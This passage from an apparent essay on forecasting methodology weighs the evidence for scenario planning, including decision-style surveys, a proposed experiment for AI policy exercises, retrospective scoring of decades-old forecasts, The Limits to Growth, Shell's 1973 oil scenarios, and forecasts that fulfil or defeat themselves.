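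Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, surveyed 170 people before and after scenario projects at ten American organizations. Participants' average score for "rational" decision-making fell from 3.78 to 2.71 on a five-point scale, while their average for "intuitive" decision-making rose from 2.91 to 4.02. They also reported relying more on other people, avoiding decisions less and making fewer snap judgments. The answers of a comparison group of 44 people who took no part barely changed, except that they reported avoiding decisions more.

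These changes are large, but scenarios probably did not cause all of them. The people in the comparison group were volunteers, and Bodin and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random. They call the 44 people a control group in some places and list the lack of a control group as a limitation in another. Chermack had developed the scenario method they were testing. The survey also covers habits, which people could hardly have changed by the end of a workshop, so the answers may reflect how participants wanted to see themselves.

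Even if the change were real, it might not be an improvement. The "rational" items include double-checking sources and making decisions systematically, though Bodin and colleagues see the shift as a move away from linear thinking and towards creativity. A government deciding whether to trust a laboratory's safety report would probably prefer officials who double-check sources.

Phelps and colleagues (2001) found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable. But successful companies can more easily afford scenario planning, so the correlation doesn't show that scenario planning made them successful.

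### From students and freight to AI

Many participants were students, which matters more for some results than for others. The transport experts tended to follow the scenario they were assigned despite their extensive experience, so experience is unlikely to protect officials completely. Students may be a poor guide to how much a scenario changes confidence, because that could depend on how well people know the subject. AI exercises often include both people who know the subject well and people who don't, and the same person may know only part of it. For example, a defense official may know crisis management very well but have little idea how a model learns.

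The studies' time horizons are a bigger problem, because none of the results shows whether scenarios improve judgments about AI in 2035. The transport experts looked 30 years ahead and the psychology undergraduates 50, but nobody could score either group's judgments at the time. The accuracy results come from predictions about sales one week ahead, assignments due within three weeks and world events that mostly resolved within months. The longest question in the first two years of the tournament stayed open for 418 days.

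The tasks also differ from those in AI exercises. Goodwin's students had 20 past figures for each product, while someone forecasting fully automated AI research has no past cases to use. Scenarios might be more useful there, because forecasters have less other evidence. They might also do more harm, because there is less data to correct a persuasive but mistaken story. The experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

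A direct test would randomly assign whole sessions of officials to one of five conditions of equal length. One would be a factual briefing without a story. The others would be a fast-progress scenario, a slow-progress scenario, both scenarios together, or a session in which participants write their own. Everyone would receive the same facts about AI. Researchers could then make these comparisons:

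| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Fast scenario against slow scenario | How far do people follow whichever scenario they are given? |
| Both scenarios against the briefing | Do contrasting stories add anything to the facts? |
| Writing scenarios against receiving both | Does writing scenarios make people less confident than reading them? |

Each participant would privately do the same three tasks before the session, immediately after it and three months later. They would give probabilities for about 30 AI events that could happen within a year (such as a new law or a test score), divide a fixed budget between policies, and list the events that a government should prepare for. A year later, judges who didn't know each participant's condition would check how many important developments the lists had included. The listing task would test the benefit that the forecasting tournament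 didn't measure.

The number of sessions needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, researchers would normally need about 63 people in each condition. Sessions of 12 people who influence one another would require more. If answers within a session have a correlation of 0.1, an invented but reasonable figure, the number needed rises by a factor of

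1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1

This gives 132 people, or 11 sessions, in each condition and 55 sessions altogether. RAND ran 52 sessions of its AGI exercises in about a year, so a similar organization could run an experiment this large. But the experiment would probably not detect an effect as small as that of scenario training in the tournament. Detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation would take nearly 70 sessions in each condition, although researchers could reduce that number by adjusting for each person's earlier answers or by testing people individually online.

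As a much cheaper first step, organizations that already run AI exercises could give participants a ten-minute private questionnaire before and after each session and randomly vary one part of the story, such as whether AI progress speeds up or stalls in the second turn. If the officials' budgets depended on which version they got, the sponsor would know not to treat those budgets as independent advice.

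## How past scenarios and long-range forecasts turned out

The experiments on scenarios and judgment scored predictions over weeks or months, because few researchers can wait 20 years for a result. To learn about longer horizons, researchers take forecasts published decades ago, look up what happened and count how many came true, though the count depends heavily on how they do this.

### How researchers score old forecasts

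For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, chose 17 well-known documents, and Mullins's team found original forecasts in 16 of them. The team extracted 769 statements and judged 761 specific enough to check. It then looked for at least two independent sources on whether and when each event had happened. The team counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon, before or after the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years.

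The team verified 435 of the 761 forecasts and left out the rest for lack of time or information. Of those it verified, 152, or 35 percent, succeeded. The success rate for the full set would be 20 percent if all the unverified forecasts had failed and 63 percent if they had all succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much a hit rate can depend on which forecasts are easy to check.

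Vague wording gives scorers a lot of freedom in interpreting forecasts. One forecast from 1964 said that by 1984 the military would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". Soldiers had been using the bazooka since 1942, so Mullins's team assumed it was misreading the forecast. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, discusses another 1964 forecast, that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A scorer who knows how the internet developed can easily pick the reading that makes the forecaster look clever. To prevent this, one person could fix the meaning of each forecast without knowing the outcome, and another could then check whether it came true, but this is hard to arrange for events that everyone has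 heard of.

Even a precise forecast can pass or fail depending on how it is graded. A 1972 document predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005, so the forecast failed if taken literally. The predicted level was only 3 percent too high, but the actual rise since 1972 was about 80 percent of the predicted rise. The forecast succeeded under the 30 percent rule, which allows an error of just over eight years for a 28-year forecast.

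People also remember forecasts selectively. In 2014 newspapers praised Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for that year, but nobody seems to have scored them systematically. If 1,000 people each publish a guess with a 1 percent chance of coming true, about ten will turn out to be right and seem prescient. Scoring every forecast in a document avoids this problem, but somebody still has to choose the documents, and people rarely choose obscure ones.

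### What the main assessments found

| Assessment | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000 | A good average rating from eight panelists | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | The event came within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts at least ten years ahead, on technology, population, the economy and other subjects | The same 30% rule | 35% |
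| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology in 2020 | The technology existed somewhere in the world, with partial credit | 76% on average |

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a panel's ratings of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* listed as "very likely". The panelists rated each item from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" A 3 meant "not yet", and an average of 2 or lower counted as accurate. An item with four 1s and four 3s therefore counted as accurate, although half the panel thought it hadn't happened yet. The panel rated the widespread use of computers in business favorably and human hibernation poorly.

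Whether 45 percent is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, but it isn't clear what they were agreeing to. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, looked for evidence in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which Kahn and Wiener would have accepted bets at odds between 5 to 1 against and 5 to 1 on. The top of that range is a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought the items on the main list even likelier. If so, they were far too confident. It's hard to read a list of "very likely" innovations as anything but predictions, although the book says it isn't an attempt to predict. Mullins's team applied its own rule to 32 forecasts from the same book and found that only 12 succeeded.

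The military forecasts did much better, partly because the test was easier. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took statements from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and removed any caveats. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements two years before the forecasts were due. The scientists counted a technology as available if a finished system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in any country. Some sources expected laser weapons and electromagnetic guns on aircraft while another expected neither, so at least some of these opposing statements were very likely to be right. Kott and Perconti concluded that such forecasts can help manage research spending, but they ran the Army's research laboratory and so had an interest in a good result.

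A more serious gap, which they acknowledge, is that they didn't count important technologies the forecasters never mentioned. A list of AI forecasts could score 90 percent and still leave out the most important development.

These hit rates describe particular samples, not the accuracy of long-range forecasting in general. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which Mullins co-wrote, used the same 30 percent rule as Mullins's later study. According to Kott and Perconti, 14 percent of the forecasts it assessed for more than ten years ahead succeeded. In the later study's sample, the figure for technology was 37 percent. The two studies probably differed mainly in their choice of documents.

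Comparisons within a study are more informative than comparisons between studies, and three studies found that forecasts about computing did better than forecasts in other fields. Albright's panel rated about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, but fewer than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found average scores of 0.87 for forecasts about information technologies and 0.65 for forecasts about technologies with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found better forecasts for computers and robots. Albright suggested this was because computing had been getting cheaper and better at a steady rate, which forecasters could already see in 1967. The predictions about computing power in *AI 2027* also did better than most of its other predictions.

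Mullins also found that forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, those from models 38 percent, those from "gaming and scenarios" 30 percent and those from expert opinion 16 percent. Scenarios did worse than models mostly because of one book, the 1979 OECD study *Facing the Future*. It supplied 76 of the 133 scenario forecasts, and only 19 of those succeeded. Without it, 21 of 57 scenario forecasts succeeded, or 37 percent. Scoring scenarios this way can also be unfair, because a set that gives several growth rates for the same economy must contain some wrong ones.

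Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A planner might therefore ask experts which AI capabilities to prepare for and use trends to estimate when they will arrive. But no one had randomly assigned forecasters to methods, so the difference could also come from the kinds of questions each method is used for.

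Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy but found it difficult to learn from. Most old forecasts came without probabilities, and forecasters had little reason to be careful if nobody planned to check their work. Forecasts also rarely come with a baseline that shows how hard the questions were. For example, Kott and Perconti cite a study of 18 forecasts made in 1981 about mental health care 30 years later. Thirteen were right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5 percent of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something. But nobody collected forecasts from ordinary newspaper readers in 1981, who might have done just as well. Mullins reported that all the methods beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser didn't find her model of guessing convincing.

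Predictions of AI's arrival also have a poor record. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed the 95 predictions that Sarma and colleagues cite, and found that a large share put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. They also found that current predictions resemble failed ones. But a prediction can only have failed if its date has passed, so few of the failures can have long horizons. The resemblance is a reason to distrust the method used to produce the dates, but it doesn't show that the next 20-year prediction will be wrong.

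### *The Limits to Growth*

Scenario writers who use system models can learn more from *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Donella Meadows, the systems scientist who popularized stocks and flows, wrote it with colleagues at MIT for the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems. They used a computer model called World3, in which population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another, and ran it to the year 2100 under different assumptions. Four of the runs matter most for later comparisons:

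| Run | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Past relationships continue without major policy changes | Resources become costly to extract, and industry, food and population decline during this century |
| Doubled resources | The same, with twice the resources | Growth lasts longer, then pollution causes the collapse |
| Comprehensive technology | Recycling, pollution control and higher farm yields | Growth still ends, but the decline is milder |
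| Stabilized world | Similar technology, plus deliberate limits on population and industry | A lasting balance |

In the book's standard run, the collapse comes well after 2000. Many people remember the book as a failed prediction that the world would run out of various metals before then, because of a table showing how long *known* reserves would last if consumption kept growing. Mullins's team could verify only three forecasts from the book, two of which succeeded, so its count is almost no evidence about the model.

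In a 2008 paper, Graham Turner compared the runs with data for 1970 to 2000. He found that the standard run fitted best and the stabilized world run did not fit. In 2021 Gaya Herrington used later data and a newer version of the model. She found the closest fit with the doubled resources run, which ends in collapse, and the comprehensive technology run, which doesn't. She noted that the runs had barely separated by the time her data ended.

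A simplified calculation shows why they separate so late. If the world has enough of a resource to last 250 years at today's rate of use, but use grows by 4 percent a year, the resource runs out after 60 years. With twice as much in the ground, it lasts 76 years. After the first 30 years, people have used 23 percent of the smaller stock or 12 percent of the larger one. If scarcity starts to raise costs only when half is gone, people could not tell from population or industrial output up to that point which stock they had.

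The good fit is therefore evidence that World3 reproduced several decades of growth, which many simpler models could also have done. It is weak evidence for the turning point that made the book famous. Researchers could test the model sooner by looking at quantities on which the runs differ early, such as the share of investment that goes into extracting resources.

### Shell and the 1973 oil crisis

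Energy forecasts have often been poor. According to Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002), forecasters underestimated the importance of surprises, and many major studies predicted that the United States would use more energy in 2000 than it did. Shell's planners are famous because they seem to have anticipated one such surprise, the 1973 oil shock.

In the early 1970s most oil companies expected supply to keep growing at fairly stable prices. Pierre Wack's team at Shell asked what the governments of oil-producing countries would want. Some of them were about to earn more than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to leave oil in the ground. The team wrote scenarios in which these governments limited production and prices rose sharply. It also wrote scenarios in which supply stayed plentiful, and showed managers how many unlikely events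 that would require. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers cut supply, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. The team had identified producers' motive and power to restrict supply, but it hadn't predicted the war or the date.

In his 1985 account of what Shell did, Wack wrote that managers who had worked through the scenarios understood the change sooner than their competitors, and that Shell was quicker to slow the expansion of its refineries and adapt them to lower demand. Shell's position among the large oil companies improved over the following years. Wack admitted that his team's first attempt had failed to influence managers because it only laid out uncertainties they already knew about.

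The story shows that scenarios can direct attention to a cause that conventional forecasts miss, but not that they usually help. Shell was one of seven companies that dominated the international oil trade, and one of them had to come out of the crisis best. People would probably have credited whatever was distinctive about that company, whether scenarios, a lucky choice of oil fields or an unusually good chief executive. Even if scenarios made no difference, the one company known for them had a one in seven chance of coming first.

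People also picked the case because it turned out well. A fair test would include General Electric, which was using scenarios at the same time, and the many companies that took up the method after 1973. Later stories have the same problem. Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario work in the 1980s, describes how its planners considered a Soviet economic collapse that would bring cheap Russian gas to Europe, and how Shell then invested less in expensive wells. Shell's planners must also have written scenarios that led managers to waste money, but books about scenario planning are unlikely to include those.

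Shell's archives might provide better evidence. If some divisions worked through the scenarios before October 1973 and others didn't, a historian could compare how quickly each changed its investment plans. More open-minded managers may have asked for the scenarios first, which could bias the comparison, but the divisions belonged to the same company and faced the same crisis.

### Should anyone score scenarios?

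Many practitioners think hit rates are the wrong test. *What we got wrong*, a review of past errors by the European Union Institute for Security Studies, describes foresight as a creative exercise that doesn't have to be completely accurate to be useful. The US National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) similarly concludes that even a forecast can succeed without being accurate. This makes sense for a set of contrasting scenarios, most of which can't come true. But people who say scenarios are useful rather than accurate should be able to say what users will do better and check whether they do.

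Fergnani and Chermack (2021), in *The resistance to scientific theory in futures and foresight*, argue that the field has avoided this kind of question. They say its norms and beliefs have prevented scientific theories of how foresight works in organizations and kept the field outside mainstream social science. Such a theory would explain the effects of foresight methods rather than predict which future will happen. One example might be that contrasting scenarios make managers less overconfident because several outcomes become easy to imagine. That claim is testable, and the sales experiment by Goodwin and colleagues counts against it. Chermack's own survey of decision styles had no random assignment, which shows that good tests are hard to arrange even for people who want them.

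Ten experts replied, and several welcomed the challenge. Minkkinen (2021), in *Rigor and diversity in the futures field*, called it an excellent starting point for discussion. Hodgkinson (2021), in *Why appealing to the virtues of scientific theory (and method)*, agreed about the problem but doubted that appeals to theory would change what practitioners do. When he once urged practitioners to use behavioral science to find out which of their tools worked, one well-known participant's response shocked much of the room. Similar appeals have had little effect in neighboring fields such as personnel selection, where employers keep using methods with weak evidence behind them. He recommends that researchers and practitioners design and test tools together.

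Two other replies concerned how the field should build its theories. Cairns (2021) presented *Resistance to hegemony in theorising scenario methods* as a manifesto against letting one approach to theory dominate. *The reception of theory in futures and foresight* (2021) pointed out that Fergnani and Chermack relied on two well-known articles about what counts as theory but left out a third from the same debate, by the sociologist Paul DiMaggio. The paper considered DiMaggio's article especially helpful for meeting Fergnani and Chermack's challenge.

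One objection to testing scenarios by experiment comes from critical realism, a philosophy which holds that causes are real but produce their effects only in some circumstances. If scenarios help one company but not another because their cultures differ, a laboratory result may not apply to either. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) argue that experiments are still useful if researchers distinguish direct replication, which repeats the same procedure, from conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a different procedure. If contrasting scenarios reduced overconfidence among students forecasting sales, officials planning for AI and managers choosing investments, the effect would probably not be specific to one setting.

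This answer seems right. It also separates scoring scenarios as predictions from testing whether using them improves decisions, which the dispute tends to mix up. A practitioner can consistently refuse the first and agree to the second.

One possible compromise is to score the whole set and ask whether any of its scenarios contained what happened. A vague enough set always passes. Suppose, in an invented example, that planners choose three quantities and divide each into four equally likely ranges, which gives 64 equally likely combinations. They then write four scenarios:

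| How specific each scenario is | Combinations the set can cover | Chance of passing by luck |
|---|---|---|
| One range for each quantity | 4 of 64 | 6% |
| Two ranges for each quantity | 32 of 64 | 50% |
| Two ranges for two quantities, nothing about the third | 64 of 64 | 100% |

The test is meaningful only if someone works out the last column before the events happen. Outside forecasters could do this by estimating the probability of each combination, since real quantities aren't independent and don't divide neatly. Even then, each set of scenarios gives only one result. If 50 organizations registered sets as specific as those in the first row, about three would pass by luck, so ten passes would be impressive. A set can also pass without helping anyone if its users ignored the scenario that came closest.

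### Forecasts that change what they describe

Scoring a forecast assumes that it doesn't affect the outcome, but famous forecasts often do. Moore's law is the best-documented case. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade, from about 60 to about 65,000. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. The chip industry later turned the trend into a plan. From the 1990s, industry groups published roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would require and when.

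No chipmaker could produce a new generation of chips alone, because it needed better manufacturing machines, materials and design software from other companies. Each supplier had to decide years ahead when to have its part ready, and one that finished early would have no buyers. A shared forecast gave them all the same date. Chipmakers could also use it to judge how fast their competitors were likely to improve, which is why Moore called his law more or less self-fulfilling.

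Moore's forecast can't explain all of the progress in chips. They were improving quickly before he wrote about them, and the physics of transistors let engineers keep shrinking them for decades. An industry roadmap for doubling the speed of passenger aircraft every two years would have failed however many companies believed in it. Nobody knows how much slower chips would have improved without a shared timetable, because there was no second chip industry working without one to compare against.

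Forecasts about governments can defeat themselves. In the earlier invented example, a laboratory has a 40 percent chance of hiding automated research if the government sends no inspectors, and a 10 percent chance if it does. Suppose now that the more alarming the published forecast is, the likelier the government is to act, so that a forecast of *f* gives a probability *f* of inspections. The chance of concealment is then

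0.1*f* + 0.4(1 − *f*) = 0.4 − 0.3*f*

If forecasters publish 40 percent, the true chance falls to 28 percent. The only figure that stays correct after publication is 31 percent, where *f* equals 0.4 − 0.3*f*. To calculate it, forecasters have to know how the government reacts to forecasts. Publishing the 10 and 40 percent separately is simpler, since both stay correct whatever the government decides.

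Self-fulfilling forecasts create a different difficulty, because two conflicting forecasts can both be accurate. Suppose governments are more likely to start an AI race if a respected forecast puts the chance of one above 50 percent, because each expects the others to believe it. The chance of a race is 80 percent after such a forecast and 20 percent otherwise. A forecaster who publishes 80 percent and one who publishes 20 percent will then both be well calibrated. Their accuracy can't show which forecast should have been published, although publishing 80 percent makes a race four times as likely.
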